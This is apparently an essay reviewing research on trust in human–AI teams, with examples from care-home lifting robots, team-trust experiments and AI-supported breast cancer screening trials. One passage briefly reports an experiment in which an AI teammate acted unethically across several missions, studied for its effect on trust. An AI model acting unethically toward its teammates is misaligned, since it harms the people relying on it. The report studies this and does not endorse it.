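Suppose twelve residents each need a ten-minute lift every morning, and the home used to send two workers to each lift, which took four hours of staff time. With a robot and one worker, it takes two hours. The home can spend the two hours saved on longer conversations with residents, or it can take them off the rota. If each worker then watches two lifts at once in neighbouring rooms, staff time falls to one hour and each resident has company for half of her lift. In any of these arrangements with the robot, the home could truthfully tell families that a team of humans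 and robots looks after their relatives.

The families can use the three-level model to reply that a highly dependent resident needs a person she knows, and that the home has taken that person away. But the model does not establish how many minutes of Denise's time are enough, which is what a manager and a family would argue about.

Robots may also save less time than managers expect. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* recommends that a robot defer to a human when it is unsure, for example about whether someone has fallen. This works only if someone is close enough to take over. In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, caregivers expected a robot to reduce their workload but did not fully trust the technology. They asked for content restrictions, remote lockouts and an emergency stop.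 Someone has to watch the robot to know when to stop it, and the paper warns that such controls can shift mental effort back to staff.

The objection is therefore much stronger against the label "team" than against the model. A care home could answer most of it by stating who will be in the room and for how long, and by testing the robot with the staffing rota it plans to use.

### Is the robot a member of the team?

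Calling a lifting robot a team member may seem odd, since nobody calls a hoist one. Sweeney (2022) argues in *Trusting Social Robots* that our dealings with social robots involve a façade, which makes trust easier but can also undermine it. Unlike trust in a human, trust in such a robot has to rest on an independent judgement that the product is reliable. On this view, Ruth's family should check the robot's safety record as they would a hoist's, and the team is the staff who use it.

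*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), by contrast, reports that care staff and therapists saw the robot as a team member whom they could support, for instance by helping a resident get dressed if the robot needed assistance. This is weak evidence that the robot is a team member, since staff also step in when ordinary equipment fails, such as a jammed trolley.

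They also wanted the robot to report on residents' condition when one member of staff hands a resident over to another. The paper warns that if the robot passes this on without residents' consent, they could feel that staff are watching them through it. Human colleagues share information too, but Denise can decide that Ruth's tears on Tuesday were private, whereas a robot will report whatever the home and the manufacturer have set it to report.

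It hardly matters for safety testing which view is correct, because somebody has to test Denise and the robot together either way, but it matters more for blame. If the home calls the robot a colleague, people may be tempted to partly blame it for an injury, which makes no more sense than blaming diagnostic software. It seems safer to call the robot equipment when deciding who has which duties. This is compatible with sociotechnical trust, whose central idea is that people should judge the worker and the robot together.

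The remaining objection is that the team is so short-lived. Ruth's team forms at eight in the morning and breaks up ten minutes later. If Hawley is right that trust is partly a belief that the other party has a commitment, it is hard to see how such a brief team could have one. If Ruth's daughter finds a bruise on Friday and wants to ask about Tuesday's lift, she can't ask the team, because it no longer exists.

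A defender could point out that ambulance crews deserve trust even if they met only that morning. This is a good reply, but they deserve it because each member has a job with lasting duties and the ambulance service answers for all of them. In Ruth's case, Denise and the home would have the lasting commitments, and someone other than the team has to answer for how well it performs the lift.

### Handlers

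Another way to deal with short-lived teams is to make the relationship between worker and machine last longer. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people working with autonomous AI systems whose reasoning they can't follow should see themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. Wood writes mainly about war, but mentions medicine as another field where mistakes quickly kill people.

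In Wood's proposal, the handler trusts the AI system, although Wood often speaks of human-machine teams. The proposal is therefore more a rival to sociotechnical trust than a version of it. It concerns Denise's trust in the robot and gives Ruth no particular role.

Wood attributes this trust to familiarity. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, who knows more about why animals behave as they do. Handlers should therefore be present while the system is being trained, try to trick or break it, decide when to use it, and help repair it. Wood compares this with buying a trained dog, which will not simply obey a new owner.

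Under this proposal, Denise would spend weeks lifting sandbags with the robot at Ruth's home before it lifted anyone. She might learn that it stalls when a blanket covers a sensor, or that it sways when the sling is loose. An agency worker would know none of this, so the proposal gives a home another reason to keep its permanent staff.

Familiarity has limits, some of which Wood acknowledges. A dog's mistakes are usually its own, but networked AI systems can repeat one mistake across many machines. If an overnight update changed the lifting speed in every home a company runs, Denise's experience would be with an older version. Like the family doctor with the mole-reading software, she would also see too few cases to learn much about rare failures.

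Wood borrows four aspects of trust, which are whether the other party is capable, reliable, ethical and sincere. Wood thinks a system that nobody can see inside could still earn trust on the first three, but finds it unclear how an AI could be sincere. Llorca Albareda and colleagues stop near the same point, since a relationship like Ruth and Denise's seems to need sincerity. Wood still wants handlers to view AI systems as collaborators, to keep the handlers alert to surprises, while granting that the systems are not yet agents. Viewing a system this way may suit a trained handler, but for Ruth it would strengthen the façade that worries Sweeney.

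The largest difference is who answers for mistakes. Wood makes the handler responsible for what the AI system does, just as a dog handler is responsible for taking off the muzzle. This makes it clear whom to hold responsible, and it is fair when the handler has real authority. Wood's military handler can halt a strike that would put too many civilians at risk and has some say over retraining the system after a mistake.

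Denise has eleven more residents to get up before breakfast and no second worker to call. She didn't choose the robot or set its speed, and she may not be allowed to refuse to use it. If it injures Ruth, holding Denise responsible would blame the person least able to prevent the injury. A home that wants her to act as a handler would have to let her leave the robot off when it seems wrong to her, and keep a colleague free to help her move Ruth without it.

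## Experiments on trust in teams with an AI member

If people can trust a team of humans and machines in its own right, their trust in the team should depend on more than their trust in each member. Suppose Denise now shares the lifting robot with a colleague, Sam, on the morning shift. She may trust Sam and the robot individually but not trust the team, because Sam tends to start the lift before she has checked the sling. Or she may trust the team more than either Sam or the robot, because Sam is good at noticing when the robot has gone wrong.

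Psychologists have tried to measure this kind of trust by asking team members about it, so their results concern staff like Denise and Sam, not Ruth or her daughter.

### What trust in a mixed team would consist of

Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, propose a framework that treats team trust as a separate concept, and illustrate it with a team of two people and two AI agents. In the framework, members can trust an individual, a pair or the whole team, and AI agents can trust as well as be trusted. Trust in each case consists of a belief about how trustworthy the individual, pair or team is, judged by ability, benevolence and integrity, and a belief about the trust relationship itself.

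In a team of four, each member judges the three others, which makes 12 judgements of individuals. Each member can also judge all six possible pairs, including those they don't belong to, which makes 24 more. Each member also judges the team as a whole. According to the framework, the 36 judgements of individuals and pairs influence the four judgements of the team but do not replace them.

These are propositions rather than findings, and Ulfert and colleagues had little evidence to base them on. Their search found 186 articles, only four of which dealt with mutual trust or trust in the team as a whole. Two of the four were experiments, and both measured such trust from the perspective of a single human member.

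The AI agents are the team members whose trust is most doubtful. An agent's "trust" is a stored value, such as the probability that a nurse will finish a task, calculated from past experience, recommendations and reputation. Anyone who thinks trust requires a motive or a sense of obligation will deny that this is trust. Even if it is, nobody knows how to combine an agent's 84% with a nurse's rating of 4 out of 5. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human‑AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether people and AI can share a trust belief.

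### From individual ratings to a team score

Researchers usually give the team's human members a questionnaire and average their answers, which can hide disagreement. If Denise rates her shift 5 out of 5 and Sam rates it 3, the average is 4, the same as for a shift where both workers answer 4.

Before averaging teammates' answers into a team score, researchers check two things. Within-group agreement compares the spread of answers inside a team with the spread that random answering would produce. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in answers lies between teams rather than within them. Agreement can be high while the intraclass correlation is low. If nearly everybody in every team answers 4, teammates agree closely, but so do people from different teams, and the scores don't distinguish one team from another.

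Ulfert and colleagues themselves note that averaged self-reports may miss the different levels of trust and how it changes. They suggest looking more at behaviour, such as whether members share information.

### The experiments with pairs and threes

*Would you trust an AI team member?* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) reports the fullest test so far. Its two experiments tested whether people trust a teammate less if they believe it is an AI, and whether this lowers their trust in the team.

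The participants, mostly students, joined an imaginary product team at a smartphone company. They designed a fitness app, once for students and once for people over 65. Each version required six decisions, such as how often the app should send reminders, and each decision had three options, one of them correct. The researchers had divided the 12 facts needed to find the correct options among the members, so a team could do well only by sharing them. Members communicated by text chat, had 20 minutes for each version, and could earn a few euros extra for good decisions.

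One member of every team was a software developer. In about half the teams, the researchers told everyone that the developer was an AI. They had another participant play the AI because chatbots at the time could not hold a natural enough conversation. All the developers, "AI" or human, practised the same rules for writing messages, including one to stick to facts and avoid emotion. The chat identified people only by their role.

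This design isolates the effect of labeling a teammate as an AI. The "AI" was about as competent as the human developers, so any difference in trust should come from what people believed about their teammate and how they behaved as a result. But for the same reason, the experiments can't show how people respond to the mistakes that real AI systems make.

The first experiment had 247 teams of two, a designer and a developer. The second had 106 teams of three, which added a marketing expert. Participants rated their trust in each teammate on a five-point scale that separates cognitive trust, which rests on competence and reliability, from affective trust, which rests on closeness. They also answered questions about their trust in the team as a whole and how strongly they identified with it. The table gives the average ratings by the members who worked with the developer.

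| Rating | Pairs with "AI" | All-human pairs | Threes with "AI" | All-human threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the developer (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the developer (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with the team (up to 7) | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

In the pairs, cognitive trust and identification were both lower with an "AI", by about a third of a standard deviation. The difference in affective trust was small enough to be due to chance. Overall, trust in the partner was 0.25 points lower (95% interval 0.02 to 0.47), and about half of this difference was mediated by how trustworthy the designer thought the partner was. Georganta and Ulfert had also expected people to trust an AI less because it seemed less similar to them, but found no sign of this.

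Trust in the team was 3.80 in pairs with an "AI" and 4.00 in all-human pairs. The difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .061), but a correlation the paper reports for the same comparison passes it. These results therefore don't establish that the label made no difference to team trust in pairs.

In the three-person teams, no difference between teams with and without an "AI" member was statistically significant. The correlation between having an "AI" member and team trust was −.04 (95% interval −.23 to .15). People who trusted their teammates more also trusted the team more, and this was equally true with and without an "AI".

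The participants who played the AI knew that their partners were human, yet trusted them less than developers in all-human pairs trusted theirs (3.57 against 3.85). The lower trust in these pairs was therefore not only a judgement about AI. Designers may have written more curtly to what they took for a machine, or pretending to be a machine may make people feel detached.

### Why the threes might differ from the pairs

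Georganta and Ulfert suggest that a second human may affect whether people trust a team with an AI member. In a pair, the AI is the designer's only teammate, so a designer who can't see it as one of "us" has nobody else to identify with. They recommend that organisations start by introducing AI into teams with at least two other humans.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody assigned people at random to pairs or threes, and the two experiments took place at different times with partly different populations. Chance could also easily produce the gap between the two results. Team trust was 0.20 points lower with an "AI" in the pairs and, judging by the correlation, about 0.04 points lower in the threes.

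The experiment with teams of three was also too small to detect a modest difference reliably. With 106 teams split roughly in half, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, but the difference in team trust in the pairs was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The results from the teams of three are therefore fairly good evidence against a large drop in team trust, but hardly any evidence against a drop like the one in the pairs.

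The team score was noisy too. Agreement between the two human teammates was .88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the average rating of the team was 4.25 out of 5, so most people were giving similar answers whichever team they were in. The intraclass correlation was only .11, which is not reliably different from zero, and the averaged score had a reliability of .19. Two people who had just spent most of an hour in the same team were therefore barely more alike in their trust in it than two people from different teams. Georganta and Ulfert thought the agreement was high enough to justify averaging the teammates' ratings, but it seems more likely that teammates had not yet formed a shared level of trust.

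That would not be surprising after so little contact. The teams had one short meeting to introduce themselves and two to do the task, then disbanded. Tielman and colleagues point out that people adjust their trust as they see how a system performs over time. Some writers also think trust is irrelevant where nothing is at risk, and the worst outcome in this experiment was a smaller bonus. Denise and Sam will work together for months, the robot will sometimes jam, and a mistake could break Ruth's hip.

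Georganta and Ulfert also suggest that the label was too weak, since the "AI" had no voice, face or body and people may have stopped thinking about it. This could explain why the effects were small in general, but not a difference between pairs and teams of three, because the label was the same in both.

The experiments also bear on whether trust in a team is separate from trust in its members. In the pairs, the correlation between trust in the partner and trust in the team was .82, so the two questionnaires were measuring nearly the same thing, which makes sense when the team has only one other member. In the threes, the correlation was .42, so trust in the team could be much more distinct from trust in the teammates. But participants in the threes rated their teammates after the first version of the app and the team after the second, 20 minutes later, whereas participants in the pairs gave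 both ratings at the end. That delay could explain some of the difference between the two correlations.

### When an AI joins an existing team

Care staff usually already work together when they get a new system. An experiment by Greta Ontrup and colleagues comes closer to this situation. According to RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Ontrup works, small teams first worked on brainstorming tasks and then received a third member, either another human or an AI system.

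Teams that received an AI were less cohesive (members felt less connected), and their members identified less with the team. Members also identified less with the AI than with their human teammates. But psychological safety, which is how safe people feel to speak up, did not differ.

The lower identification conflicts with Georganta and Ulfert's finding that identification in teams of three was almost identical with and without an "AI". One possible reason is that two people who have already worked together notice a newcomer more. Another is that a group coming up with ideas together may miss human company more than a group assembling facts. Nobody has yet varied familiarity and task separately, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

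The loss of cohesion may not affect safety. Denise and Sam might feel less like a unit once the robot arrives but still lift residents just as carefully. If they are still willing to tell each other when something looks wrong, the home has kept the part of teamwork that probably prevents most injuries. But people who feel less attached to a team may be less willing to stay late or cover for each other, and a one-off brainstorming session would not show this.

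### How trust and distrust spread

Adding up members' trust is also misleading if the members influence each other. In an example from Ulfert and colleagues, a nurse who does not trust an AI system may affect how much a doctor trusts it. Researchers were slow to study this. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that one of the trust models it discusses did not cover groups of three or more, or how distrust might spread through reputation.

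In *You, Me, and the AI*, Erengin and colleagues (2024) studied cases like that of the nurse and the doctor. They found that people's trust in an AI teammate tended to follow a human colleague's view of it, unless they thought the colleague was untrustworthy. If Sam is new and respects Denise, her opinion of the robot may therefore affect Sam's trust in it more than anything the home says about it.

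For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human–AI teams about how trust and distrust spread between teammates. Interviews can reveal reasons that a rating scale would miss, such as whether someone changed their mind because of an argument or to avoid a disagreement. They can't show how large the influence is, because people are often unaware of what has influenced them. In related research on how trust spreads between separate human–AI teams, Duan found that participants favoured their own side in how much they trusted both the team and whoever was spreading trust or distrust.

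However, distrust of an AI teammate does not always seem to spread to human teammates. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* describes an experiment in which an AI teammate acted unethically over several missions. The unethical behaviour affected nearly every measure of trust in the study, but it was mostly unrelated to how much participants trusted their human teammate. By the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its level in the first.

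These findings make team scores harder to interpret. Suppose Denise and four colleagues all rate the robot 5 out of 5. If each formed that opinion separately, after many lifts, a manager has five pieces of evidence that the robot works well, but only one if the other four are repeating what Denise told them. Even then, the five workers share an attitude, so by the usual definition they have more of a common state than a team that disagrees, but their agreement doesn't show that the robot deserves the rating.

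### What researchers call a team

Many studies of "human–AI teams" involve no team of humans. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 papers that reported such experiments. In 34 cases the team was one human and one AI. Often the AI made a recommendation and the human accepted or rejected it, as a family doctor does when using software to check a mole. In other studies, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission together. Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments by how the members depended on each other, divided roles, led and communicated, and found five main types of team. They doubt that results from one type carry over to another.

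In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full and recorded which people were involved, what the AI did and what kind of result each paper reported. In 27 of the papers, one person worked with one AI, and 14 of these described their results with team or collaboration terms, such as "team performance" or "coordination". Of the 23 papers on groups of human peers, 20 used such terms. A reviewer who searched for them would therefore mix the two kinds of evidence.

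Shi and colleagues use two clinical studies to illustrate the problem. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Both studies are useful, but only the intensive care study provides direct evidence of how clinicians coordinate with each other, because the endoscopy study did not observe teamwork.

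Titles and abstracts don't reliably show which kind of arrangement a paper studied. Shi and colleagues had two language models classify papers from their titles and abstracts, with and without extra search information. All four runs agreed on 59 papers, but the full texts showed that they were wrong about 20 of those.

The figure of 14 in 27 is not an estimate for the whole field, because Shi and colleagues chose the papers to cover a range of arrangements. They also assigned the terms by keyword, and a paper that calls a doctor's use of software "collaboration" may not be claiming anything about human teams. Their coders often disagreed at first about which arrangement a paper described, which suggests that many papers are unclear on the point. But the objection does not depend on the exact count. If only one human is involved, no two members can share an attitude, so "team trust" is that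 person's opinion.

Shi and colleagues also found that only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. Most of the rest described the AI only as present or visible. A result can mean something different depending on who could see the output.

Suppose a hospital ward uses software that scores each patient's risk of falling. If only the doctor sees the score, nurses who trust it are trusting what the doctor tells them. If the whole ward sees it on a screen, a nurse who knows that a patient has just been given a sedative can object that the score is too low, and the staff can correct the software together. If the ward manager can also see who ignored a high score, nurses may follow it to protect themselves, whether or not they trust it. If a study found "high reliance on the AI" in this ward, any of these arrangements could explain it, but only the second would give much reason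 to trust the team.

### What would support a claim about a team

Shi and colleagues and Tielman and colleagues each list what a study should report. Their lists overlap, and for a claim about trust in a working team the most important questions seem to be these:

- Whose trust did the researchers measure, and was it trust in the AI, in a colleague, in the whole team or in the employer?
- Who could see the AI's output, and who could see what others did with it?
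- Who could accept, reject or overrule it?
- How did the members depend on each other, and how long had they worked together?
- What would have happened if they had got it wrong?

A care home company could survey 60 workers on 30 two-person shifts about whether they trust their shift team. For most purposes this gives it 30 observations, not 60, because the two workers on a shift share the same robot and residents and hear each other's opinions. The company would also have to check that workers on the same shift agree with each other more than with workers on other shifts, because otherwise it has measured individual opinions rather than team trust.

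To find out whether Denise's trust in the shift is more than her trust in Sam and the robot combined, experimenters should ask her to rate all three separately. They could then test whether her rating of the shift predicts anything that her ratings of Sam and the robot do not, such as how often she goes back to check a sling that Sam has fastened.

It would also need to count unsafe lifts, because trust in a shift does not guarantee that it is safe. In Georganta and Ulfert's experiments, team trust was only weakly correlated with task performance (.10 in pairs and .06 in teams of three). In the experiment with the unethical AI teammate, trust in the human and AI teammates was not significantly related to individual performance.

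## Breast screening: testing the reading arrangement

A team can trust itself and still work badly, so someone has to measure its results. Breast screening suits this because programmes record who read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and learn over the next few years which women had cancer. Researchers can therefore test a whole arrangement of radiologists and software, not just the software.

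Suppose Helen, who is 56 and has no symptoms, goes for a routine mammogram. She wants the programme to find any cancer she has, but she would rather not spend two weeks waiting for further tests if she has none. Her chances of a missed cancer or an unnecessary wait depend on who looks at her images, how much they can see of each other's opinions, and who decides when they disagree.

### Three ways to read a mammogram

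In many European programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, which is called double reading. In Germany they read independently, and if either finds the mammogram suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In southern Sweden the second radiologist can see what the first one decided. Double reading takes a lot of time for a modest gain. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. It also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts the share of cancers detected in the German programme at about 70% between 2011 and 2016.

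In AI triage, software looks first and determines how many radiologists look afterwards. Lång and colleagues used this procedure:

1. The software gives Helen's mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads it if the score is 1 to 9, and two read it if the score is 10.
3. The radiologists know the score. If it is 8 or more, they read the images unaided and then again with the software's marks on suspicious areas.
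4. They clear Helen, recall her or refer her to a consensus meeting. Only humans can recall her.

Software can also replace the second reader. One radiologist reads Helen's mammogram, the software assesses it separately, and human arbitrators settle disagreements. Researchers are testing this with 700,000 women at 30 British sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

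### What a pair of readers finds

Suppose the software finds 90 of 100 cancers and a radiologist finds 80. If either can trigger a recall, the pair misses only the cancers that both miss. If their misses are independent, the radiologist finds 8 of the 10 cancers the software misses, so the pair finds 98. If she also misses all 10, the pair finds 90, the same as the software alone.

If both must agree before a recall and their misses are independent, the pair finds 72 cancers, because the radiologist confirms 80% of the 90 cancers the software finds. Under this rule, the pair finds more cancers when their misses overlap. If all 10 of the software's misses are among the radiologist's 20, the two agree on 80 cancers.

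False alarms follow the same arithmetic. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of healthy women and the radiologist wrongly flags 5%, again independently.

| | Either can trigger recall | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, independent misses | 98 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Cancers found, radiologist misses all that the software misses | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy women flagged, independent false alarms | 14.5% | 0.5% |

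If the 100 cancers occur among 15,000 women, the first rule finds 98 of them and recalls about 2,160 healthy women. The second rule, with the same software and the same radiologist, finds 72 and recalls about 75 healthy women. Even with perfect software, the second rule would find only 80.

So the two accuracy figures are not enough to predict how the pair will perform. The programme also needs to know the rule and how far the errors overlap. Real errors do overlap to some degree, partly because a tumour hidden in dense tissue is hard for anyone to see. Training also affects the overlap. The developers of the Swedish trial's software trained it on data that included earlier mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed, which is a sensible way to teach it to detect what radiologists might overlook.

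Two radiologists may notice more of the same things than a radiologist and a machine. Karin Dembrower, who led a Swedish screening trial, says in Capio S:t Göran's *10 gånger fler cancerfall hittas när AI har flaggat en mammografiundersökning* that radiologists tend to agree and to see the same things. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the mammograms of 115,973 British women to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's software, in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The human and the software together caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had caught.

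False alarms also overlap. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study in which software and radiologists each raised false alarms in 10% of examinations, with an overlap of 13%. That is small, but slightly more than the 10% expected if the errors were independent.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software used in the Swedish trial with a later version. The later version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the figure for cancers that were diagnosed between screening rounds stayed at about 45%. On this evidence, the update mostly helped with cancers that radiologists were already finding, so the greater accuracy may add little.

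### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly allocated 105,934 Swedish women to AI triage or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers, recalls and readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results, which cover interval cancers, meaning those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one was due. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

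| | AI triage | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI triage found 29% more cancers per woman with 44% fewer readings. The small rise in recalls and the 12% fall in interval cancers could both be due to chance. For interval cancers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the result shows that triage was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that triage was better.

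The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening with triage found 76 more cancers than double reading, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and finding those earlier is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm. Triage found 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, while double reading found 45. Lång and colleagues had already raised the possibility of overtreatment.

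The researchers changed several things at once, so these results may not be due to the software alone. The software ranked mammograms well. In an analysis of the first 80,000 women, the 7% of mammograms that scored 10 contained 208 of the 244 cancers found with triage. But radiologists also knew each score, and Lång and colleagues wanted it to affect how they worked. They expected radiologists to look harder at a mammogram that scored 10 and to be slower to recall a woman whose mammogram scored 3. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the radiologists' response to it.

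The researchers told the radiologists to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the early analysis, the radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 such women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. These figures are useful evidence about reliance, but they don't show why the radiologists cleared the other women. A radiologist might clear a high-scoring mammogram because she distrusts the software or because she recognises a harmless cyst.

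The trial is even less informative about what the women trusted. Only 127 of the first 80,160 who came for screening opted out. The low number could reflect confidence in AI, confidence in the Swedish screening programme, or the tendency to accept a default. A woman in Helen's position would not have known which group she was in, and her appointment would have been the same in either. If she trusted anything, it was more likely the programme than a particular product or the radiologists, whom she never met.

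MASAI gives strong evidence that its reading arrangement worked at one unit in Malmö, where all the reading took place and 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues expect differences between radiologists to matter more than differences between technical systems.

### The PRAIM study

The German PRAIM study covered many more settings but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists reading their mammograms between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI support. For 260,739 women, at least one of the two did.

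The viewer tagged more than half of mammograms as normal before anybody read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net" alert, which appeared only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram clear. The alert showed her the suspicious area, and she could then change her decision or keep it. Because the alert came after her first judgement, that judgement was less dependent on the software's, although the "normal" tags may still have influenced her.

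After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates did not differ significantly, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Radiologists saw the safety-net alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077, of whom 204 had cancer. They also found 20 cancers among mammograms that the software had tagged as normal.

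Before adjustment, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and recalls were higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4). Some radiologists had read the "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and checked the result in several ways. The evidence is good, but the size of the benefit depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

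This switching also shows why use is a poor measure of trust. The AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult cases, and its annotations did not display properly in other viewers, which was awkward at consensus conferences. Some radiologists just wanted the zoom, but a manager who looked only at usage figures might conclude that they trusted the AI with easy cases and distrusted it with hard ones.

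Eisemann and colleagues calculated that readings would fall by 56.7% if radiologists stopped reading the mammograms tagged as normal. Nobody worked that way during the PRAIM study, which did not directly measure any saving in work.

### When radiologists overrule the software

In practice, programmes usually let one reader raise a suspicion and ask other people to decide, rather than use either of the simple rules in the worked example. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how this arbitration affects the result. They took old mammograms from two London centres, put Google's software in place of the second reader, and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. They had usable records for 45,602 women. They counted any cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those from the next screening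 round, which makes every sensitivity figure look low.

Recalling everyone flagged by either the first reader or the software would have caught 65.4% of the cancers, compared with 55.7% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 49.2% and 48.0%, so the advantage shrank from nearly ten percentage points to about one. Arbitration also prevented many needless recalls, since specificity with the software rose from 88.2% to 96.8%.

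The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 arbitrators who replied said they had only "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options. These results don't by themselves show that they should have trusted it more, because they also correctly overruled it on 2,307 healthy women. Always following the software would have meant needlessly recalling about 25 more healthy women for each additional woman with cancer. And in 36 of the 84 overruled cancer cases where the location was known, the software had marked the wrong place.

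Telling radiologists to trust the software more therefore seems a poor remedy, because they need to know when it is right. Some had already noticed patterns. Twelve said it was unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, often harmless), and 12 said it was unreliable in cases with earlier mammograms, which it doesn't analyse. This is the specificity Lee and See ask for, although a radiologist who has learned to discount calcifications may discount one that matters.

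In Dembrower's trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a software reader assessed the mammograms of nearly 55,000 Swedish women, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone, but only 4.6% of those flagged by the software alone. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. That works out to about 5 cancers found per 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, and about 10 per 1,000 flagged by the software alone.

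The radiologists seem to give a colleague's suspicion more weight than a flag from the software. Dembrower's team points out that this may not be mistrust, because the software may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. The harm from this habit depends on how many of the women who were flagged but not recalled are later found to have cancer.

### Are humans and AI better together?

Before these studies, the best general evidence was discouraging. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone, but 0.23 worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Yasseri and colleagues report the same pattern.

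This average combines gains and losses. When humans were better than the AI, combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two. When the AI was better, combining them gave a loss of 0.54. In one set of experiments, people judging bird photographs scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to defer. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

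AI has improved a lot since 2023, and some software, like Microsoft's, outperforms doctors working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses when people worked with AI that outperformed them. The screening results don't refute this, because MASAI and PRAIM compared AI-supported reading with human reading and had no group with AI alone. Both studies confirm the finding that people do better with AI than without it, but they don't show whether the software would have done better without the people.

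In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms had been tagged as normal in the AI group and found 20 cancers, or about one for every 95 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that without any human reading of these mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group and recalls 15% lower. This suggests that human reading of these mammograms added little on average, but it mattered greatly to the 20 women whose cancers were found. A programme would have to decide whether finding these cancers justified the recalls and the radiologists' time.

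In more than 95% of the combinations in Vaccaro and colleagues' data, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between human and AI in advance. Triage partly divides it, because the software allocates the second reader and humans decide on recalls. This may partly explain why triage did well, but nobody has compared it directly with other arrangements using the same software and radiologists.

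### Finding out what went wrong

Testing only the team is enough until its results change. The programme can then find the cause only if it has recorded the radiologist's and the software's verdicts separately. In the worked example, where either reader can trigger a recall, the team flags 14.5% of healthy women. Suppose this rises to 19%. The radiologist's false alarm rate may have doubled from 5% to 10%, or the software's may have risen from 10% to nearly 15%. Both give the same total, but the first calls for a conversation with the radiologist and the second for a change to the software's settings.

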